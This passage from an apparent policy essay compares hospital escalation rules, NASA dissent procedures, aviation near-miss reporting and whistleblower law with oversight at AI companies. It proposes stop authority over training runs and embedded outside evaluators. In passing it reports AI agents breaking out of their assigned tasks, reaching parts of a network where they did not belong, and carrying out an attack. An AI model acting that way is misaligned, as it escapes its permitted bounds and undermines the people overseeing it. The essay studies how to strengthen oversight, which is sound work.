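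Chen, Flabouris and colleagues (2009), in *Baseline hospital performance and the impact of medical emergency teams*, reanalysed the same data and found that the hospitals with the worst baseline rates improved most after introducing a team. For each extra event per 1,000 admissions at baseline, the later fall was 0.59 larger. Teams may help most where care is poor, but a hospital that happens to have a bad two months will usually look better afterwards whatever it does, and the control hospitals showed a similar pattern for cardiac arrests.

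### Later reviews

Maharaj and colleagues combined 29 studies and found that hospitals with rapid response systems had 13% fewer deaths among adult patients and 35% fewer cardiac arrests. These results look much better than MERIT's, but 24 of the studies only compared a hospital before and after it introduced a team, and cardiac arrests can fall without one. They fell in nine of MERIT's 11 control hospitals, which had introduced no team, according to the figures Chen and colleagues published for each hospital. A before-and-after study at any of those nine would have attributed the fall to whatever the hospital had changed that year.

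The larger effect on cardiac arrests may also partly reflect how arrests are counted. If a team's visit leads to an order not to attempt resuscitation, a patient who then dies may not be counted as a cardiac arrest. *Evaluating the effect of delayed activation of rapid response teams*, a review protocol, describes the evidence on deaths as mixed and notes most studies suggest some reduction in arrests.

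The number of calls probably matters. *Effect of the medical emergency team on long-term mortality following major surgery* describes one Australian hospital that spent 12 months preparing its staff, three times as long as the MERIT hospitals. Its staff made 48.7 calls per 1,000 surgical patients, more than five times the MERIT rate, and long-term mortality fell. The comparison is loose because surgical patients are not typical of a whole hospital. But it suggests that getting staff to use the criteria is harder and takes longer than writing them and printing them on badges.

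### Whether a nurse's worry predicts anything

The trials tested the numerical limits and the concern criterion together, so they can't show what the concern criterion adds. Studies of nurses' worry come closer to showing this.

Douw and colleagues reviewed 18 studies and found 37 signs that made nurses worry, which they sorted into ten groups. Some were changes in vital signs too small to reach a calling limit. Others were harder to measure, such as a strange look in the patient's eyes, a stalled recovery, or a feeling that something was wrong. Nurses could be worried before the vital signs changed at all. The review found it unclear whether adding worry to the calling criteria improved patients' outcomes.

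Nurses described gut feelings to interviewers, but gut feelings did not appear as a reason in the studies that analysed actual worry calls. Those calls were about problems such as breathing trouble, confusion and chest pain. The forms may have had no space for a feeling, or nurses may have waited until they had a symptom to report. If they waited, the criterion gave them less freedom than it seemed to.

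In *The fifth vital sign?*, Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019) asked nurses on four wards to score their worry about each patient on a five-point scale at the start of every shift, and again if their worry changed. Across 31,159 patient-shifts, worry predicted deterioration within 24 hours. The nurses could have caused some of that link themselves, because a worried nurse may press for a transfer to intensive care, which then makes the worry look like a correct prediction.

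The study recorded 169 events, about one for every 184 patient-shifts, so even a good predictor will raise many false alarms. If a high worry score made an event ten times as likely, about 95% of high scores would still not be followed by one. That is acceptable if worry only brings a colleague to the bedside for ten minutes. Byrne, Massey and colleagues (2025), in *When Nurses Worry*, add that hospitals often include worry in their warning tools without making clear what it means.

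### Martha's Rule

In England, patients and their families can now escalate too. Martha Mills died in 2021, aged 13, after developing sepsis in hospital. Her parents had raised concerns several times, and a coroner ruled that she would probably have survived if doctors had moved her to intensive care earlier. Under Martha's Rule, which hospitals began to introduce in 2024, patients, relatives and staff can phone for an urgent review if they think a patient is getting worse and nobody is responding. Staff must also ask patients at least once a day how they feel.

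The reviewer should be a suitably skilled clinician from outside the team treating the patient, as the law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper explains in *Martha’s Rule Expands Into Maternity Services And A&E* (2026). The caller doesn't have to diagnose or prove a problem, but can't insist on a particular treatment.

The firm also gives the latest NHS figures. From September 2024 to July 2026, hospitals received 19,177 calls, 72% of them from families and carers. In total, 5,660 calls concerned an acutely deteriorating patient. Reviewers moved 749 of those patients to intensive, enhanced or specialist care and changed the treatment of 2,683 others. So about 18% of all calls led to a change in care for a deteriorating patient.

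NHS England's *Martha's Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) has the most useful figures for judging a concern criterion. English hospitals already use an early warning score, which adds up measurements such as heart rate and temperature and triggers a review at a set level. The table covers deterioration calls between June 2025 and March 2026 for which staff had recorded a score beforehand.

| Result of the call | Score would have triggered a review | Score would not have triggered a review |
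|---|---|---|
| Transfer of care | 90 | 254 |
| Other change in treatment | 270 | 994 |
| Advice only | 79 | 568 |
| Total | 439 | 1,816 |

The early warning score would have missed 81% of these patients, and 69% of those missed went on to have their care changed. Patients the score catches usually get a review without anyone phoning the helpline, so the 81% figure does not mean that the score misses most deteriorating patients. NHS England asks readers to be cautious and does not present the data as a comparison of the two methods. But the data do show that people were often right to worry about patients whose scores had not reached the threshold.

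The figures can't show how many lives the calls saved, because there is no control group and some patients would have received the same treatment a few hours later. The NIHR Patient Safety Research Collaborations' *National Martha's Rule Summative Evaluation* lists whether the rule reduces patient deterioration as a question researchers have yet to answer.

A right to escalate helps only those who know about it. According to NHS England's *1,000 NHS staff call Martha’s Rule helplines in first 18 months*, 32% of survey respondents had heard of the rule, and people with more education were four times as likely to know of it. An interim evaluation found barriers for isolated patients, people with cognitive impairments and people who have difficulty with the language.

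### Why staff don't call

The table also shows people failing to follow a rule that already applied. In 439 calls, the patient's score was high enough to trigger a review through the normal process, but someone still needed to call the helpline. Reviewers changed the care of 82% of those patients. Perhaps nobody had escalated, or someone had and the response was slow or inadequate.

Rank is one of the best-documented reasons frontline staff do not speak up. In a 1966 experiment by Charles Hofling and colleagues, a stranger claiming to be a doctor phoned 22 nurses and ordered twice the maximum dose printed on a drug's label. Twenty-one were ready to give it. Nurses today may be more willing to refuse, but Luck reports in *More than 500 lives may have been saved by Martha's Rule* that Martha's parents still blame "hierarchy, poor communication and some doctors' resistance to being challenged".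 They were responding to news that hospital staff had used the Martha's Rule helpline themselves. Staff are meant to call it when they are worried about a patient and do not think colleagues are responding, and by March 2026 they had made 1,937 calls.

Fear of blame makes staff wait for stronger evidence. If a nurse calls the team and the patient is fine, everyone can see her mistake, but if she waits and the patient gets worse, several people share the responsibility. Under Martha's Rule, 60% of staff calls concerned real deterioration, against 29% of calls from families. Clinical training is the obvious explanation, but staff may also call only when they are nearly sure, so a high share of correct calls can be a sign that they are afraid to make wrong ones.

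Workload has a similar effect, because a call takes time and the nurse has other patients. Staff may also fail to notice the trigger. Maharaj and colleagues write that ward staff are unlikely to measure vital signs more than five times a day and often get breathing rate wrong. Past false alarms discourage both the people who receive warnings and the people who raise them. A nurse who called out a team unnecessarily last week may expect the team to be unwelcoming today.

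### What hospitals have tried

Education is the most common remedy, but it had limited effect in the MERIT hospitals. Four months of it nearly tripled the number of calls, yet staff made no call for most of the patients who later went to intensive care. Training people to speak up has also disappointed. In a randomised trial published in 2016, Daniel Raemer and colleagues gave practising anaesthetists a workshop on challenging colleagues, then put them in simulated operations where something was going wrong. The trained anaesthetists spoke up no more than those who had not yet had the workshop.

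Changing the situation seems more promising than changing the person. When researchers repeated Hofling's experiment in 1977 with a drug the nurses knew, and let them talk to colleagues, only two of 18 were ready to give the overdose. It isn't clear whether the familiar drug or the chance to talk made the difference, but giving a worried worker somebody to consult is easy to arrange.

Martha's Rule sends the call to a different team, so the caller does not have to persuade the person who dismissed her. The daily question also spares patients from having to start the conversation themselves. According to NHS England, the question prompted 448 of the deterioration calls between June 2025 and March 2026, and 80% of those led to a change in care. In wired-gov's *Implementing Martha's Rule*, a member of staff says that colleagues felt less able to use complex procedures and that hierarchy and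 confidence mattered more than the written policy. This is only one person's impression, but it fits the MERIT result.

Hospitals have also tested stop authority. Peter Pronovost and colleagues described a Michigan programme in 2006 in which, except in emergencies, nurses and other staff could stop a doctor who skipped a hygiene step while inserting a tube into a large vein. The median infection rate in 103 intensive-care units fell from 2.7 per 1,000 days of tube use to zero within three months. But the units introduced a checklist and several other measures at the same time, and there was no control group. A later English programme modelled on it saw a similar improvement, which researchers concluded was probably part of a wider trend. The Michigan result at least shows that hospitals could let junior staff interrupt senior ones without obvious harm to patients.

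### Who may stop an AI system

No AI developer is known to have published a rule that gives a named frontline role the right to halt a training run or an evaluation. The table shows how much power the published rules give frontline staff.

| Decision | Closest published rule | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Halting a run | OpenAI expects its teams to pause if they can't dismiss a top-severity alert within 30 minutes | A named role that may stop a run because of a concern |
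| Restarting a run | OpenAI has promised to clarify who can approve this | The approver and the conditions |
| Reviewing a refusal to refer a user to police | None found | An assessor independent of whoever refused |

OpenAI's 30-minute rule starts with an alert from a monitor, so it gives no authority to an engineer who is worried by a transcript when no alert has fired. OpenAI's promise to let qualitative signals block a launch comes closer to a criterion based on staff concern, but it applies to launches and does not specify who can invoke it.

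A company could borrow the hospital design almost unchanged. Any engineer, tester or on-call responder worried about a run could call in a small team from outside the project, which would have to review the run within a fixed time. If the run could reach outside systems, the on-call responder could also pause it during the review. The pause control would have to work, unlike the automatic stop that reportedly failed in September.

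A rule that tells staff to act when they are concerned works only if someone is concerned. The responders who let the run continue on 27 June were apparently not concerned enough to want it stopped, so giving them the authority to stop it would have changed nothing. The company would still have needed a fixed rule requiring a pause whenever agents break out of their assigned task.

Restarting a run should be harder than stopping it. A person who stops a run may have only a suspicion, and requiring proof would undermine their power to stop it. Whoever restarts it has had time to investigate. It seems reasonable to require a written explanation of what caused the concern, a search for earlier alerts, and approval from someone whose deadline doesn't depend on the decision. Such a search would probably have shown OpenAI's leaders the June finding before they restarted the cyber evaluations in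 July.

### When a manager refuses to refer a user

Some OpenAI employees reportedly wanted to contact the police about Jesse Van Rootselaar, but managers refused. Under a rule modelled on Martha's Rule, any of those employees could have asked for a second assessment by a specialist in violence who did not report to those managers. The specialist would have read the messages and explained the decision to the employee. OpenAI already uses mental health and behavioural experts in difficult cases, but has not said whether a reviewer can consult them after a refusal.

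The company would have to decide whether the assessor could order a referral or only recommend one. If she could only recommend it, the case would go back to the person who had already said no. If she could order it, she would need the same written standard as everyone else, or users' privacy would depend on which assessor was on duty. A reasonable compromise is to let her make the final decision but not relax the standard. That would help when managers misjudged a case, but not when the standard was too strict, which may have been the problem in June 2025.

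A second assessment also reduces the user's privacy somewhat, because one more person reads the conversation, but this intrusion is small compared with a police visit.

### Cost and misuse

The usual objections to stop authority are that pauses waste expensive computing and that nervous or hostile employees will use it too often. The expense is easy to compare with the risk. Suppose a four-hour pause costs $200,000 in idle computers and staff time, and a serious incident would cost $100 million. By the formula for setting a threshold, a pause that would prevent the incident is worthwhile if the chance of one is above about 0.2%. A responder who has just seen agents in a part of the network where they don't belong could easily think the chance was higher.

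This works only if the pause is short. A two-week halt to a large training run might cost hundreds of times as much as a short one, and an on-call engineer should not be able to impose that alone. The company could let her pause a run for a few hours and require a second person to extend it. Michigan's exception for emergencies is also worth copying, because stopping a system that customers rely on may itself cause harm.

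Martha's Rule offers some reassurance about overuse. *NHS to expand ‘life-saving’ Martha’s Rule to all A&Es* (NHS England, 2026) reports a record 1,678 calls in July 2026. That is an average of fewer than eight for each of the 221 hospital sites, and about one for every 900 admissions in England. A pilot in the emergency departments of seven hospital trusts produced 69 calls between September 2025 and March 2026 and needed no extra clinical staff. Most calls turn out not to be about deterioration, but many of those raise a different medical problem, such as a delayed test. Up to March 2026, hospitals had classed only about 8% of all calls as non-clinical concerns.

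This evidence covers requests for a review, which interrupt very little. Nobody has published figures on how often AI staff would stop a run if they could, or how often they would be wrong. Employees at an AI company may also have motives that relatives at a bedside don't, such as opposition to the project or rivalry with the team running it. Logging every stop and looking for patterns would expose someone who abused the power. The company would have to avoid punishing single mistakes, because the MERIT hospitals had far more trouble with staff who didn't call than anyone has reported with staff who called too often.

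## Routes for warnings that bypass management

A nurse who calls a rapid response team bypasses her immediate colleagues but stays within the hospital. When senior managers discount a warning, the employee who raised it needs a route they don't control. Such routes range from mild, such as a rule that managers must answer the employee in writing, to drastic, such as taking the evidence to a prosecutor. Routes further from management are harder for managers to block, but the people who receive the warning usually know less about the case and take longer to act.

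### A duty to answer dissent

While the space shuttle Columbia was in orbit in January 2003, NASA engineers asked for photographs of its wing, which a piece of foam had hit during launch. Managers turned them down. One engineer, Rodney Rocha, wrote an email calling the refusal wrong and bordering on irresponsible, but did not send it to the managers. The wing failed on re-entry and all seven astronauts died.

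NASA has a procedure for handling a "dissenting opinion." An engineer who disagrees with a decision can accept it or ask for her dissent to be recorded. If she asks, she and the manager write down the facts they agree on and their reasons for disagreeing, then take both to the next level of authority. The official there decides in writing, and the engineer can appeal again, eventually to the head of the agency.

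Under this procedure, a manager can't stop a warning by ignoring it, but those above him can still reject it. Someone also has to be willing to sign the dissent, and an engineer who writes an angry email but doesn't send it may not file a formal objection either.

Apparently no AI developer has published a rule like NASA's. The two OpenAI employees who emailed executives about limited monitoring were reportedly told that testing had to stay on schedule. NASA's procedure would have required the executives to defend that answer to someone more senior, or to the board if they were top executives.

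SB 53 contains a weaker duty, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). Large developers must give certain employees an anonymous way to report concerns, and must give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the company's response. A company could probably comply for some time by writing that it was still investigating.

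### Safety officers and board committees

The board that investigated the Columbia accident found that NASA's shuttle programme paid for the safety staff who were supposed to check it. It recommended that the safety office at headquarters have direct authority over those staff and its own budget.

In June 2006, the head of that office, Bryan O'Connor, and NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam could still break off its tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, arguing that the crew could wait on the International Space Station for rescue if the shuttle was damaged. O'Connor and Scolese recorded their objections but did not appeal, and Discovery returned safely.

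One safe flight is weak evidence that Griffin was right. But he knew about the objection, explained why he was overruling it, and had a fallback for the crew. In 1986, the officials who gave final approval for Challenger did not know that Thiokol's engineers had opposed the launch. An independent reporting line can at least inform officials of such objections, even if the same officials still make the final decision.

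OpenAI has two bodies that could do a similar job. One is the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee whose advice executives can reject. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported in 2025 that the group's leaders served one-year terms, which OpenAI said would balance continuity with fresh perspectives. A leader who will soon need another job in the company may hesitate to contradict the people who assign it.

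OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, made up of directors of its nonprofit parent, can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it, under commitments OpenAI made to the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025. The committee can use this power in sub-threshold cases only if it hears about them. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, argues that the nonprofit must answer for how it handled the Hugging Face incident. It isn't clear whether the committee knew about the alert of 27 June or the employees' emails before the attack.

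Anthropic's 2024 policy let staff report suspected breaches anonymously to a Responsible Scaling Officer and directed complaints about that officer to the board. The officer was Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer. He had the standing to slow a release but also a large interest in the company's success.

Six companies promised an independent board committee in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement they signed on 29 September 2026. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the committee will receive reports from an internal oversight team and an external auditor, and must ensure that the company fixes the problems they find. The committee will therefore hear about a case below the escalation threshold only if the team or the auditor mentions it.

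Greenberg Traurig writes that SB 53 requires large developers to give directors quarterly summaries of employees' reports and the company's responses. Those summaries should include concerns that managers dismissed, although the law covers only concerns about catastrophic risk or violations of SB 53.

### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the industry had no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

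The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, began inviting reports of near misses in 1975. Many pilots did not trust a regulator that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which cannot punish them, took over collecting the reports. The FAA still pays for the system. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and dispatchers can report directly to NASA, and their employers can't intercept the reports.

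The reporter writes her name on a detachable strip. NASA's analysts may phone her with questions before they stamp the strip with the date and return it as proof that she reported. They remove identifying details before adding a report to the public database. If they see an urgent hazard, they alert the FAA or another organisation that can deal with it. NASA claims it has never revealed a reporter's identity.

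The immunity doesn't stop the FAA from recording a violation it learns of from another source. But the FAA won't fine the pilot or suspend her licence if she reported the violation within 10 days, did not break the rule deliberately, and has no violation on record from the previous five years. It also can't use her report as evidence against her.

These protections do not cover accidents or crimes, and NASA passes such reports to the authorities with the names attached. The FAA can also act against a pilot whose mistake shows she is unqualified or incompetent. The system is therefore designed mainly for honest mistakes and near misses, which the AI reporting laws mostly leave out.

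NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports in a typical recent year and has collected more than two million in total. Because reporting is voluntary, these counts can't show how often a problem occurs. Suppose pilots make a certain error 1,000 times one year and report 10% of them, which gives 100 reports. The next year they make it 800 times and report 25%, which gives 200. Reports have doubled although errors have fallen by a fifth. From the second year's reports, NASA could safely conclude only that the error happened at least 200 times that year, assuming each report is honest and describes a different event.

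NASA also can't make anyone act on a report. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, American pilots filed several reports about the model, and one captain called its flight manual "inadequate and almost criminally insufficient". The Dallas Morning News found these reports in NASA's database the following March, after a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. Some of the pilots may have been describing a different fault, and the FAA already knew about the first crash, but a warning had reached the right system months before the second crash and the aircraft kept flying.

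A similar system for AI would have given the OpenAI team that saw agents using a message board in May 2026 somewhere to report it. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lets any member of the public report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services, but it has no such route for near misses that fall short of the definition. The office must review developers' reports and "may" review the public's.

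Anonymity would also be harder to protect than in aviation. Thousands of pilots fly the same kind of aircraft, but a report about agents in a cyber evaluation of an unreleased model might identify one team at one company. A reporting system for AI incidents would probably have to delay publication or combine several cases, which would make its warnings less useful to other developers.

### Whistleblower law

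Whistleblower laws protect an employee after her employer finds out who she is. The table compares the Californian and European protections with a bill in the US Senate.

| | California, SB 53 | EU Whistleblower Directive | US AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026 | Still in committee in June 2026 |
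| Who is covered | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants | Employees, former employees and contractors |
| What they can disclose | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law | A breach of the AI Act | A security lapse, a violation of federal law, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger |
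| Whom they can tell | The attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate | The employer or an authority, and in some cases the public | Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss, among others |
| Remedy | Legal fees for a successful claim, and court orders against retaliation | Set by national law, including compensation | Reinstatement and double back pay |

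Existing federal laws protect some AI workers, such as those who report securities fraud, but they were not written for AI safety. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) gives California's definition of a covered employee, and Legisletter's *S. 1792* describes the Senate bill's progress and remedies.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve a model providing expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful supervision, or escaping control. The law would almost certainly not have protected an OpenAI reviewer for reporting the company's decision on Jesse Van Rootselaar or calling the Canadian police, because the danger was a shooting by a user.

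An engineer worried about the message board in May would also have struggled to argue that more than 50 lives were at stake. She might have had a better case if OpenAI was breaking its own safety framework, because SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. That requirement gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague, since employees can't report a breach of a threshold the framework doesn't set.

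Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, criticises the law but credits it with protecting internal reports and requiring companies to remind staff of their rights. An older Californian law protects employees more generally when they report suspected violations of law. This leaves a gap for decisions that are legal but dangerous, including many cases below the escalation threshold.

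The European directive is broader in that it lets a worker go public if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger to the public is imminent. Organisations that receive a report must acknowledge it within seven days and normally give feedback within three months. The directive's value to someone employed in San Francisco is doubtful, however, because she would have to enforce a European protection against an American employer.

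None of these laws is yet known to have changed an AI company's decisions. California's attorney general will publish the first anonymised summary of employees' reports in 2027.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak was the main technical contact for METR and Redwood Research.

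Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, only in person and without details, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. In his post, quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said that talking to METR was his job. He believed that OpenAI had really fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety groups. He denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property.

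Wang wrote that OpenAI had fired her for accessing an executive's email. She had once needed the inbox for work, and said she could not get the IT department to remove her access.

OpenAI's research leaders replied that all three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". They said the company had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described, and that it had never fired anyone for raising safety concerns. The full statement, published in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, does not identify the breach. OpenAI also told NPR, whose report KJZZ republished, that the three had broken its policies more than once. METR declined to comment.

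Outsiders can't tell whether the breaches were a pretext for the dismissals without seeing the policies and the evidence. Wang's account shows that OpenAI had at least one real event to investigate, but a company can cite a genuine breach and still be acting for another reason. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026), an opinion piece, presents the dismissals as an example of the danger of self-policing. Its writers help AI whistleblowers, and their argument is strongest if the breaches were a pretext.

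The dismissals may deter other employees even if OpenAI was right to make them. Someone who hears that colleagues lost their jobs partly over contact with evaluators, and can't find out what those colleagues did wrong, will probably tell evaluators less. OpenAI could reduce this effect by publishing clear rules on what staff may share.

The researchers sent a letter about their concerns to board members and OpenAI's safety bodies, including the Safety and Security Committee. The public reply came from research leaders, who are part of management. The committee may have replied privately, but a route to the board reassures staff more when they can see that the board has answered.

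SB 53 would protect only some of the conduct in dispute. It doesn't protect covered employees who tell METR about a danger, but it could protect Korbak's warnings to his own managers if he reasonably believed they concerned a catastrophic risk. If he showed that the warnings contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him anyway.

### Evaluators inside the companies

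Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested models before release. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes independent evaluations of early versions of its models on subjects such as deception and hacking. Evaluators who test only the model do not learn about alerts that on-call staff dismissed.

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic pledged to give outside evaluators access comparable to an employee's, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match it. A month later, Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly dispute without revealing what they cover.

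UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic encourages staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues working on the same risks. A rule like this could have prevented some of the confusion at OpenAI.

The agreements OpenAI signed with four organisations on 16 November are all narrower than Anthropic's agreement with METR. The table lists the terms and a judgment of whether each evaluator is likely to see cases below the threshold.

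| Evaluator | What it can examine | Limits on publication | Sub-threshold cases? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Most of what risk staff can see, but no customer data, legal advice or model architecture | Narrow redactions | Yes, except in customers' conversations |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological chapter of a risk report | Needs approval | Probably not |
| METR at OpenAI | Transcripts and monitoring records from one large training run | Confidential information | Yes, within that run |
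| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training records and flagged behaviour, for four months | Confidential information, and some of what staff say | Some |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models and tests of their alignment, for six weeks | Nothing on internal-only models | Probably not |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models, including during training | Main audience is OpenAI's own researchers | Unclear |

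The blogger TheZvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues they fall well short of Altman's pledge. The evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and none of the four is assigned to check whether the company follows its own safety practices. An evaluator could therefore find that a monitor had worked properly in June without ever asking why people let the run continue.

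The restriction on Transluce would matter in a case like Hugging Face, where most of the agents ran on an internal model. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may disclose the refusal, so readers would at least know that something was missing.

Even with the broadest access, most cases may go unread. If METR's six employees each read 50 transcripts a week, they would cover 300 of the roughly 100,000 that Anthropic's monitors flag, or 0.3%. AI tools can search the rest, but one of the researchers on METR and Redwood's Hugging Face investigation, which relied heavily on such tools, later wrote that the results were often wrong or missing key details.

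None of these arrangements seems to cover decisions about reporting users to the police. METR can't see customer data at Anthropic, and OpenAI's agreements concern its models. Keeping evaluators out of private conversations is reasonable, but it means no embedded evaluator would have seen a case like Van Rootselaar's. A privacy regulator or vetted auditor could instead read a sample of dismissed cases with the names removed.

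### Secrecy, security and dependence

AI companies worry that evaluators will take trade secrets to rival companies. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports, citing two unnamed people, that as late as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators published. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over whole reports.

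The worry about secrets is reasonable, because the details of how a company trains a model can be both valuable and necessary for judging its risks. But some of the proposed remedies would damage the evaluations. One was to have company employees watch the evaluators work. A frontline worker is unlikely to describe an ignored warning with her employer's representative in the room, which is presumably one reason METR has asked for private interviews. Banning evaluators from working at two companies at once would protect secrets with less harm to candour.

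Evaluators can also create security risks. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models had gone beyond their intended boundaries in tests involving two outside partners. These incidents may be a better argument for stronger controls during testing than against embedded evaluators, who can work on the company's own hardware under its security rules.

Dependence on the companies is harder to remove. According to METR's *Featured Research*, METR accepts no payment for its evaluations but relies on companies for access and for free use of their models. A company that dislikes its conclusions could decline to invite it back. METR has still been willing to criticise a company it depends on. In May, METR (2026) published a review which found that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and five months later Anthropic gave it much deeper access. Outsiders cannot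 see what other evaluators may have softened to keep their access.

Other evaluators have closer commercial ties. Anthropic's first choice as an embedded evaluator was Faculty, which the consultancy Accenture owns. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

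OpenAI's choices raise the same concern. TheZvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion, though Goodfire declined. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can, in many cases, approve who joins the research teams and choose which staff those teams interview. The magazine's publisher has sued OpenAI, but the published terms support much of this criticism. If OpenAI picks the interviewees, it can leave out the people whose warnings it dismissed.

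Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the way regulators place permanent examiners in large banks, according to UA.News. But those examiners work for the regulator, and the bank can't choose or dismiss them.

### Auditors and investigators with legal backing

The White House accord also requires each company to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. OpenAI counts its four agreements towards this requirement. Business Standard notes that the accord does not name a common auditor or test method, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes it as voluntary. The auditor can bypass management by reporting to the board committee, but management may still decide which files the auditor sees.

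Illinois will require companies to be audited from 2028, but the audits will reveal cases below the escalation threshold only if auditors examine a sample of dismissed warnings. An auditor who checks only that staff followed the written rule could approve a company whose threshold is far too high.

Investigators with legal powers can go further because they don't need a company's invitation. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports the attorney general's claim that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". A court can order a company to produce internal messages and closed files, including those it never showed an evaluator. But California sued four months after the attack, and OpenAI has good reason to contest what it must hand over.

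Aviation has a permanent body for this work, the National Transportation Safety Board, which can demand evidence after an accident and publishes its own conclusions. It can't force the FAA to change a rule, but the Department of Transportation must answer each of its recommendations in writing within 90 days.
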